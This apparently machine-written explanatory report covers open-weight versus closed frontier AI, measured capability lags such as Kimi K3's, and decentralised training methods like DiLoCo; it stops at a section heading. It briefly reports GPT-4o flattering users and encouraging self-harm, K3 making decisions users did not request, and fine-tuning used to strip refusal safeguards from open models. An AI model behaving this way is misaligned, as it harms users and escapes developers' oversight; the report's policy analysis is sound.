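# Open-Weight and Decentralised AI Alongside Closed Frontier Models: Can Both Last, and What Can Be Overseen?

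## What open-weight, closed and decentralised AI are, and the claim that they can coexist

An open-weight AI model has published weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people use the model through the developer's app or an API, which lets their own software send requests and receive answers.

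The strongest models of 2026 are closed, and a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train them in very large datacentres. Open-weight models, whose weights are published, follow some months behind. A much smaller movement trains models on computers that independent contributors pool over the internet. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached at the time. People who want a more plural field call the frontier "monolithic", because a single company builds each of these models at datacentre scale. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called such companies monolithic "compute singletons" in the newsletter *ImportAI 449*. Whether open and decentralised AI can last beside the monolithic frontier is partly a question about markets. It also matters for safety, because publishing a model's weights changes what anyone can do about the model later.

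### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer that runs a model on its own machines can monitor how people use it, limit or block accounts, add safeguards, investigate abuse and switch the model off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, lists these controls and notes that the developer loses all of them for every copy that someone downloads. Whoever holds a copy can retrain it, remove its protections, compress it to run on cheaper hardware and pass it on, and the developer may never find out.

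*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers protect a hosted model in layers and why publishing the weights weakens each one. Filters that scan requests and answers are separate programs, so a user who has the weights can leave them out. The tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the weights, but fine-tuning (a short further round of training on chosen examples) can remove it, and people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models for that purpose. Identity checks and usage monitoring need a company between the user and the model, and a private copy has none. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make this laborious.

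Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show the difference. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. In August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues say people now download more than three million times a month. If someone found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but the old copies would still work.

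The contrast is a matter of degree. Attackers still get past closed models' safeguards at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts. A thief who stole the weights would have the most capable models without any protection, though there was no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025. Sites such as Hugging Face can take down a published open-weight model, which stops many casual users but not a determined one. A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can also monitor those customers much as OpenAI monitors its own.

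Open-weight models bring benefits because their developers give up control over them. A hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patient records to anyone. Researchers can inspect and test it without permission, and speakers of a language that no large company serves can adapt it themselves.

### Openness of weights, openness of data, and who does the training

An open-source model is an open-weight model whose developer has also published the training data and code, though people often use the term for any downloadable model. Few developers publish all of this. Meta and DeepSeek released the weights of the Llama models and R1 without the training data or code, and Llama also carries a restrictive licence. One of the exceptions is the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3, which Willison notes came with its full training data, training process and checkpoints (saved intermediate versions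 of the model). Outsiders who have only a model's weights can mostly just test what it does, but with everything released for Olmo 3 they can also look up what it learned from.

Models also differ in where they were trained and by whom. In the simplest case, one company trains a model in one datacentre. Few places can supply several gigawatts of electricity at once, so the largest developers use multi-site training, in which one organisation trains one model across several of its own datacentres. GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 were trained this way. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a ten-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites and thousands of kilometres. In decentralised training, many independent parties use their own computers to train one model together over the internet.

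The terminology is inconsistent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used "decentralized" in a title to describe training across several sites, although a single company would own them all. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call this multi-site kind "distributed" and argue that policymakers should keep the two apart. They are right, because although both kinds use the same techniques to get by with less communication between chips, a multi-site run has an owner whom a government can question and datacentres that are hard to hide. In a fully decentralised run, contributors could come and go without anyone's approval, and nobody could stop it. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no project was yet fully decentralised.

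Nearly every leading open-weight model was trained by a single company in ordinary datacentres, in much the same way as a closed model. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as current examples, all of them Chinese. RedMonk's *Open Weight Models* (2026) lists Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines, and NVIDIA's Nemotron as rare exceptions from outside China, but these are also company products. A company decides whether to release a model's weights at the end of training, and it can decide differently for the next model. Meta, for years the best-known Western publisher of weights, released its first closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 (AI Central, *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*).

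Decentralised models are far smaller than frontier models. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin et al., 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet by participants who needed no permission to join. Clark estimates that the run used about 160 chips at a time, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for a frontier model. Decentralised projects have so far tended to publish their weights, but they don't have to. In some designs, each participant holds only a slice of the model, so a group can train a model that no member can run alone.

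### Why training needs so much more hardware than use

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. A good approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The model processes each token in a forward pass, which takes two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for that token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter and takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, or four per active parameter.

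Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training INTELLECT-1, an early decentralised model with ten billion parameters, on a trillion tokens took 6 × 10²² FLOP. The largest frontier runs at the time used roughly a thousand times as much compute as the largest decentralised ones. Running a finished model requires only the forward pass, so a thousand-token answer from INTELLECT-1 takes about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP, one three-billionth of the compute used to train it.

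Training requires fast communication between chips as well as computation. A company wants its training run to finish within months, so thousands of chips have to share the work. In conventional training they exchange updates several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. This requires very fast links, so the chips normally sit in one building. A single user running a model mainly needs enough memory to hold the weights. For a large model, that can still mean a server: GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, which fill 744 gigabytes at one byte each. Smaller models need less, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes a 2025 result that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less.

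One organisation can pay to train a model once, and many people can then use it. This also makes training an appealing point to regulate. Several laws and proposals use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. However, running a model for millions of people is also expensive and requires specialised chips, most of which are in datacentres. Kryś and colleagues count this large-scale use as a point where governments could still intervene after the weights have been released.

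### Four conditions for coexistence

Many people in the debate want or expect to have both kinds of AI. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that a thriving American AI industry needs both open and closed models. In an open letter, Microsoft (2026) called for an open ecosystem that reaches every sector of the economy, and wanted the country to judge its lead by that ecosystem rather than by a single frontier model. Clark could imagine a division of labour in which many of the models on people's own devices are trained in a decentralised way, while proprietary models run in the cloud. *What comes next with open models*, an essay in AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes three classes of model existing side by side: closed frontier models for the hardest work, large open models that compete with them and do well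 enough at many tasks, and small open models that do one repetitive job very cheaply, often directed by a closed model.

Any of these arrangements can last only if open models stay close enough to the frontier to be useful, someone keeps paying for them, governments allow them, and the misuse they make possible stays tolerable.

How close an open-weight model needs to be to the best closed models depends on the job and the price. The gap is usually measured as a lag, the time between a closed model first reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. Epoch AI measures the lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and put it at an average of four months in the first part of 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects that a single number doesn't show which capabilities the open models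 have and which they lack. A lower price can make up for a good deal of lag. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that an hour of assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and under 50 cents on DeepSeek.

Money looks like the weakest point for open developers who imitate existing models. Volunteers can write open-source software in their spare time, but training a model also takes hardware and electricity, and Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, asks who will pay for that. The only company Lambert finds with an obvious commercial reason to publish open models is NVIDIA, which sells chips to the people who build on them. Developers can cut costs through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Artzi observes that if Chinese developers rely on it as heavily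 as their American rivals allege, closed companies are covering much of the cost of open models. Open models would then depend on closed companies doing well and failing to stop distillation.

Until recently, developers could assume that governments would let them release open weights. In July 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported signs that both the US and Chinese governments meant to restrict them, for quite different reasons.

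Misuse is the hardest of the four to judge, since "tolerable" needs a baseline. The common one is marginal risk, the harm that releasing a model adds to what people could already do without it. A known flaw, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, is that a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount of harm but together add a great deal. It also matters whose abilities a release increases. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this by assuming that when a developer withholds a model, each group finds a substitute after a random wait, at a rate of λ per year. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If the model is worth q to that group, releasing it at the start would therefore add an expected q × e^(−λt) to what the group has by then.

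Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, and at 0.70 for ordinary defenders, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. At one year, release has added 0.39q for the adversaries and 0.50q for the defenders, so withholding the AI model hurts the defenders more. But an opportunistic attacker with no other route has a λ near zero and gains almost the whole of q. These rates are assumptions, and when Commey varied them along with the other inputs, each of four policies, from controlled access to release with minimal restrictions, was best under some set of values. Commey's model does establish that release is most dangerous when the likely attackers could not have got the capability any other way.

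Defenders can also prepare during the lag before a capability becomes available without its developer's controls. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the interval between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she prefers making good use of this buffer to trying to stop the capability from spreading. A six-month lag helps little if hospitals take a year to patch their software.

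### Three rival expectations

Not everyone expects coexistence, and some think open models will catch up. They have done so before, when DeepSeek V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024 on the composite score in SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*. SemiAnalysis cautions that OpenAI had spent that period making its models cheaper and faster more than smarter, while it prepared the reasoning models that came next. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* finds no visible tendency for the closed frontier to pull away and does not rule out that open models could overtake it.

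If open models did catch up, the controls on closed services would protect very little, because anyone OpenAI turned away could use an equally good model elsewhere. Oversight would have to move to the physical steps needed to cause harm. For biological weapons, *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* points to DNA synthesis, specialised equipment and controlled materials, since checks on those plausibly work about as well whether models are open or closed. Cyberattacks have no such bottleneck, so protection would depend on defenders and on testing before release.

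Lambert, by contrast, expects the gap between open and closed models to grow rather than shrink. His March 2026 essay in Interconnects puts the historical gap at 6 to 18 months and gives two reasons why it is more likely to widen. Distillation gets harder as models turn into agents that carry out long tasks, because the valuable part is now the training environment, which a company can hide more easily than a model's answers. Frontier training is also moving into fields such as law and health care, where much of the material is not on the public web. These are good reasons, but Epoch AI's figure of four months, published in May, showed no widening. Lambert would answer that public benchmarks miss many of the improvements in closed models.

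In that world, a handful of companies with easily located datacentres would hold the most dangerous capabilities. Overseers would know where to look but might see little from outside. An article in Lawfare suggests that some of the most serious future risks could come from models that companies deploy internally, and rules for public releases do not cover those models. Inspectors would need access to the companies, and the weights would need strong security because a single theft could spread the capabilities beyond those companies.

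The third expectation is that governments will shut down open-weight AI, whatever the state of the technology. In July 2026 Interconnects called a ban or indefinite delay the most likely American response to any open-weight model meaningfully more capable than GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2, and expected such a model within six months. Lambert considers a ban a serious mistake. Hedlin agrees, arguing that Chinese models would keep spreading in other countries while the United States lost its influence over their safety.

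Officials could enforce a ban against hosting sites and companies that serve the forbidden models at scale, but they could not recall copies already on private machines. As Epoch AI describes, rules that work through large datacentres also cannot reach models small enough for a decentralised network to train, and the maximum size these networks can train is growing.

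## Kimi K3 and how far open models trail the frontier

Closeness to the frontier is the easiest of the four conditions for coexistence to measure, and Kimi K3 did more than any other model in 2026 to reopen the question of how close open models are. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched K3 on 16 July and published its weights on Hugging Face on 27 July, according to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion and K3's predecessor, K2.6, has one trillion, according to the independent testing company Artificial Analysis (2026). Before K3, estimates that China was six to twelve months behind had reassured American companies and policymakers, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) recounts. K3 unsettled them, and it soon became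 part of a dispute in Washington over open weights.

### What K3 scored

Moonshot AI admitted at launch, in *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the best closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. These seven rows come from a long table of results the company published. Claude Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's flagship until June.

| Test | Kind of task | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
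|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | software engineering | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 |
| FrontierSWE | software engineering | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 66.7 |
| SWE Marathon | long software tasks | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 |
| BrowseComp | finding facts on the web | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 84.3 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | professional work (a rating, as in chess) | 1668 | 1760 | 1748 | 1600 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions, no tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |
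| MMMU-Pro | questions about images | 81.6 | 81.2 | 83.0 | 78.9 |

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted 35 results in Moonshot's table. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Opus 4.8 on 30.

Moonshot chose the tests and ran K3 at maximum reasoning effort, often in Moonshot's own harness (the software that gives a model its tools). It took many of the rivals' scores from public leaderboards, which use other harnesses. Some of Fable 5's scores may also partly reflect a weaker model, because the older Opus 4.8 answers when Fable 5 refuses a request under Anthropic's usage policy.

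Independent testers nevertheless found K3 close behind. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, another composite of many tests, K3 came within three points of Fable 5 and cost $0.94 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. That was close to GPT-5.6 Sol's $1.04, but three times the cost of GLM-5.2, the open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In a ranking of front-end code (the visible part of a website) by human preference, K3 scored 1,679 to Fable 5's 1,631, the first time a Chinese model had led it. But The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* also reports that K3 solved about 39% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%.

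Moonshot also conceded a "noticeable gap in user experience". K3 can become unstable if a user switches to it partway through a session with another model, and it sometimes makes decisions that the user didn't ask for. Similarly, SemiAnalysis staff kept using Fable 5 for their daily work even though K3 outscored it on the firm's own composite of agent benchmarks.

### What K3 takes to run

K3 stores most of its weights as four-bit numbers, or half a byte each, so 2.8 trillion weights need about 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A good laptop has at most a fiftieth of that much memory.

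K3 needs much less computation per token than its size suggests because it is a mixture-of-experts model. In most layers, each token passes through 16 of 896 small networks, called experts, plus two that every token uses. Moonshot AI's model card lists 104 billion active parameters, under 4% of the total. At two operations per active parameter, a token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The whole model still has to stay in fast memory because the next token may need different experts.

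vLLM, a common program for serving open models, calls for at least eight of NVIDIA's GB300 chips to run K3, and several such machines for heavy traffic. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips with fast links between them. Most people who use K3 will therefore rent it from a company that hosts it, and that company can monitor them.

A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own server has to use a smaller model. Tom's Hardware reports a Mozilla chart in which the best open model that fits on one server is 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one chip is 23 points below. Published figures for how far open models lag nearly always describe the largest ones, run on rented hardware, so they understate the gap for users who run models on their own machines.

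### How to measure a lag

On a graph of the best closed score over time, the line steps up at each record-breaking release. An open model that trails the frontier appears below the line. The gap in points is the vertical distance up to the line, and the lag in months is the horizontal distance back to where the line first reached the open model's score.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days the major open releases since May 2024 trailed closed models. The scores came from Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time. Each model's lag runs from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score to the day its own weights became public. K3's lag was 95 days, from 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, to 27 July. Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days in 2024 and DeepSeek R1 by 130 days in 2025, so K3's lag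 was short but had precedents.

Kimi K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, came closer to the frontier. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and its score of 337 matched what Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on 3 December, but the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until the next strong open release, so it is shortest when measured on a release day. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, level with the original Fable 5, and was 177 days behind.

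Claude Fable 5.2 was the top closed model on Raschka's chart, with 368. In November, Epoch AI gave it a record 174 on the ECI and found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a new benchmark of high-value work, though they thought it was poor at software engineering.

All these lags are measured in retrospect. Raschka could say how long ago a closed model reached K3.1 Pro's level, but nobody can yet say how long an open model will take to reach 368. Defenders need the second number to know how long they have to prepare, and they have to estimate it from the first.

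The measured gap also depends heavily on the choice of test. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, matched a closed model 2.2 months older. That is the smallest gap recorded in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb's online chart of open releases. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own set of benchmarks on the same model and put it about eight months behind. Part of the difference comes from how each chooses the closed model for comparison, but most of it must come from what the tests contain.

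### Why eight points came out as four months

Epoch AI's figure of four months is an average over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, so it includes the periods between open releases. For each day, Epoch AI (2026) took the open model with the highest ECI score and counted back to the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap in ECI score over the same days averaged 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points.

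The two halves of the 2026 result don't seem to fit together. The best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, by Epoch AI's count. At that speed, a gap of 8 points should take

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

to cover.

The phrase "not significantly better" explains the difference. ECI scores are estimates, and Epoch AI tested their uncertainty by redrawing its benchmark results at random many times and recalculating every score. An open model counted as having caught up with an older closed model if it scored higher in at least 5% of these redraws, so it could qualify even with a lower central score. When Epoch AI required the open model's central score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months, close to the seven from the arithmetic. The remaining month is probably because the frontier rises in uneven steps instead of along a straight line.

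Kimi K2.6 shows how much the rule can matter. Moonshot released it on 20 April with a score of 151.6 and a plausible range of about 148 to 159. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so by central scores K2.6 was at least five months behind. But a two-point difference is well within the uncertainty. If K2.6 also counts as level with GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2 in December, the lag is only two and a half months, measured from 5 February, when OpenAI and Anthropic both released stronger models.

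Neither rule is wrong. Someone planning defences should probably use the four-month estimate, because that is the earliest an open model may plausibly have the capability. A business comparing products has more reason to use the six-month one.

Mozilla arrived at a similar figure from different data. METR, a non-profit, rates models by the length of task, measured in human working time, that they can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's results and found open models 4.4 months behind. The task length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates held, open models would overtake the frontier in about a year. That projection is uncertain because the trend is short, and Mozilla campaigns for open models.

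### Why private tests show a larger lag

Anyone can see a public benchmark's questions, including the developers whose models will be tested on it, while the owner of a private benchmark keeps its questions secret. If developers of open models benefit more than closed developers from seeing the questions, open models will look closer to the frontier on public benchmarks than on private ones.

An analysis of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, estimated that open models trailed closed ones in 2026 by 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones. It set marks on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model an open model passed each mark. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several marks in September 2024 that DeepSeek R1 passed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The estimates were based on about 110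 such crossings. On both kinds of test, the lag had been smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since.

A model may have seen a benchmark's questions in its training data, because developers don't always filter them out. Developers can also tune a model towards a benchmark without copying it. SemiAnalysis describes how they train models in practice environments that closely resemble the benchmark's tasks. Closed developers do this too, but they also have many business customers and can learn what to fix from those customers' real work. A newer company with few customers depends more on public scores, both to guide its training and to attract attention. Epoch AI lists open models' weaker results on private benchmarks among its reasons for thinking that four months may understate the lag.

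The private benchmark results also have problems, most of which exaggerate the lag. To keep questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, where a faulty installation can lower the score without anyone noticing. OpenAI had access to some of the FrontierMath problems, which may have helped closed models on a supposedly private test. All three benchmarks that the researchers classed as reasoning are also private, so the effect of secrecy is hard to separate from the effect of subject.

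Still, other results are closer to the private range than the public one. Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind at judging furniture assembly from photographs and six to seven months behind in cyberattack skills. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, and K3's 39% on FrontierMath fits the pattern. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz put K3 at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. For general ability, six to eight months seems a better estimate than three or four, though a buyer whose work resembles the public benchmarks may see a smaller gap.

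### How far efficiency explains the catching up

Open developers are only months behind the leaders, which is surprising given how much less hardware they have. Part of the reason is that any fixed level of performance gets cheaper to reach as chips improve and better training methods get more out of each operation. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two consequences. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each developer can get further with the compute it already has, which helps the leaders as much as anyone. Leaders therefore tend to reach new capabilities first and have moved on by the time followers catch up to them, so rising efficiency does not necessarily close the gap.

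The length of the wait depends on two numbers. Suppose a leader used R times as much compute as the follower has, and the compute needed for the same result falls by a factor of g each year. The follower can match the leader's model after

t = ln R ÷ ln g years.

A follower with a tenth of the compute has an R of 10. Its wait is about 25 months if g is 3, and about 7 months if g is 60. For efficiency alone to cut the wait to four months, g would have to be 1,000.

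The value of g is uncertain, and estimates from real models vary widely. Moonshot says that K3's design and training recipe made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, released a year earlier, which is slower than even the 3× case. Epoch AI's data include a much faster gain. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, scored 128 on the ECI. Five months later, DeepSeek V3 scored 132 with 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth as much. A year of progress at that pace would put g close to 300. But Llama 3.1 used all its parameters for every token, which takes a lot of compute, so DeepSeek's advantage came partly from avoiding that design.

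The calculation also holds the follower's hardware fixed, but followers buy more chips every year. If the follower's compute quadruples annually, g × 4 replaces g in the formula, and the wait falls from 25 months to 11 in the slow case and from 7 months to 5 in the fast one. The quadrupling is an assumption, and it could be too generous for a Chinese company because of export controls on chips. Even with this growth, the wait is still longer than four months, so something else must be shortening it.

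### Published methods, distillation and tuning

Laboratories that follow a leader don't have to repeat its mistakes. Once OpenAI had shown with o1 that a model could improve by reasoning at length before it answered, other laboratories knew what to look for. In each of three periods, SemiAnalysis sees a leader make an advance, its rivals work out how, and the gap close again. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which SemiAnalysis treats as the start of the current period of AI agents. It concludes that the time to catch up halves each period.

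That trend is uncertain. SemiAnalysis also tested GPT-5.2, which came out only weeks after Opus 4.5 and was stronger on its benchmarks, and open models needed six months to match it. Each figure also measures the time to match a period's early models, and closed labs keep releasing new ones during that time. SemiAnalysis calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic now release a model every 51 days on average, so they would have released almost three more in those 4.8 months.

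K3 owes much to known methods. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* contrasts it with R1, whose developer moved to reasoning models faster than many American companies. In K3, Moonshot made familiar improvements to data, algorithms and training environments at a larger scale. Mowshowitz attributes many of K3's gains to its size and doubts that Moonshot can soon make another such jump. Moonshot released the weights with a technical report and three pieces of its training software, which other developers behind the frontier can now use.

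Distillation lets a follower train its model on answers from a stronger model, whose developer has already paid to find out what a good answer looks like. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Mowshowitz thinks K3 probably did learn from Claude, largely from Fable 5, but that this is nowhere near the whole explanation.

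Fable 5 had been public for about five weeks when Moonshot launched K3, so its answers could have influenced the last stage of K3's training but hardly the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. This is consistent with Mowshowitz's impression that K3's later training was closer to the frontier than its first stage.

Distillation can also pass through several companies. *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (Ferrari, 2026) describes a chain in which Chinese developers learn from American closed models and Western open developers learn from the Chinese ones. American companies' terms forbid distillation, and Western developers mostly comply, while Chinese developers face little enforcement. Thinking Machines has disclosed that it used Kimi K2.5 in training Inkling. If an American company blocked distillation, it would therefore also slow some of its Western open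 competitors.

Tuning to benchmarks may be the largest cause of the short measured lag, but unlike the other causes, it shortens the lag without making the model as useful as its scores suggest. If the lag on private tests is eight to ten months, efficiency and growing hardware budgets can explain most of how a follower catches up in that time, with only moderate help from distillation and published methods. Catching up in four months would require much more of that help. The short lag therefore reflects both real progress and tuning to public tests.

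### What could widen the lag

Every measurement so far compares open models with closed models that the public can use, but the leading closed developers have stronger models in-house. SemiAnalysis calculates that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. For Fable 5, it assumes that Anthropic finished training the underlying model, Mythos, in mid-February, 114 days before the release. Ergo reached Fable 5's level 175 days after that release, which would put it about 289 days, or nine and a half months, behind Anthropic's internal model. This comparison is somewhat unfair to open developers, who also test models before release, but the internal model is the relevant one for someone worried about what the most capable system can do.

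Internal models can also speed up the research that produces their successors. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) used the company's internal data to estimate that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers accelerate.

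Outsiders therefore can't check much of the estimate. The redaction also matters for the lag itself, because the access effect depends on efficient methods reaching the followers, and a leader that keeps its methods secret can keep the performance effect to itself for longer. But open developers can also use AI in their research. Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips, during the last stages of K3's own development. How much the lag widens depends on whether the leaders' better internal models speed up their research more than open models speed up everyone else's.

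When the frontier advances faster, the gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. The highest ECI score rose from about 159 in April to 174 in November, which implies nearly twice the earlier pace of 14 points a year. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI revises its scores as it adds results. If the pace has doubled, an open model four months behind would trail by about 9 points instead of 5.

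## Training models over the internet, from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B

Anyone without a large cluster of closely linked chips depends on Moonshot AI and a few other developers to publish open models. Decentralised training would remove that dependence by letting people pool computers they already have. Since 2023, researchers have found ways for those computers to exchange thousands of times less data, but gathering enough computers has turned out to be harder.

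### Why ordinary training fails over home connections

Training runs are usually split across machines using data parallelism. Each machine holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of a batch of text. It then calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how to adjust each parameter to reduce the model's errors. The machines average their gradients and all make the same adjustment before starting the next batch.

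A gradient has one number for every parameter, so each exchange is enormous for a large model. Epoch AI worked through the case of a model like DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, on home connections that upload at 60 megabits per second (Mbps). Each number takes 32 bits, and the data crosses the connection twice, once out and once back. One exchange therefore takes

2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 32 ÷ (60 × 10⁶) ≈ 716,000 seconds,

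or about eight days. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, which makes about 235,000 exchanges. The whole run would take about 5,000 years. If each exchange could last ten minutes at most, the largest model that these connections could support would have about 600 million parameters.

Datacentres avoid the problem with fast links. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the start-up Pluralis Research, puts the speed between servers at tens of gigabytes per second, more than a thousand times faster than Epoch AI's home connection. The paper also notes that because all the machines move in step, one slow or broken machine holds up the rest. Even in Meta's datacentre, the training run for Llama 3.1 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta could replace a faulty chip and restart from a saved copy, but a volunteer's computer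 may disconnect without warning and never come back.

### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, lets machines work alone for long periods between exchanges. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2023, and most later methods build on it. Each participant, or "learner", can be one computer or a whole cluster. A round of training has four steps:

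1. All M learners start with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each learner takes H ordinary training steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others. These are the inner steps, and they leave learner m with its own parameters, θₘ.
3. Each learner calculates how far it has moved, Δₘ = θ − θₘ, and the learners average these changes: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M.
4. Every learner goes back to θ and applies the average change to it. This is the outer step, and the result is the starting point for the next round.

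Suppose two learners start with a parameter at 1.00 and finish their inner steps at 0.90 and 0.94. The average decrease is 0.08, so both start the next round at 0.92. In practice the outer step also uses momentum, which moves the parameter somewhat further if earlier rounds moved it in the same direction. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, recall that using momentum gave much better models than plain averaging.

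With 500 inner steps per round, the learners communicate 500 times less often, and the 5,000-year run takes about ten years. The original experiments found only a small loss of quality at that setting. But the loss grows with the number of learners, because they drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI cites tests in which going from one learner to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Ten thousand is about 8^4.4, so if the pattern held, 10,000 learners would need about six times (1.5^4.4) as much compute as a single cluster to train an equally good model. No one has tested the method with anywhere near that many learners.

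Researchers disagree about whether the shortfall in quality grows with model size. In their 2025 survey, *Beyond A Single AI Cluster*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues warned that it might. But in later work at Google, Douillard, Rush and colleagues used eight learners and matched ordinary training at two, five and nine billion parameters. The number of learners seems to affect quality more than model size does, though these models are still small.

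### Sending smaller updates

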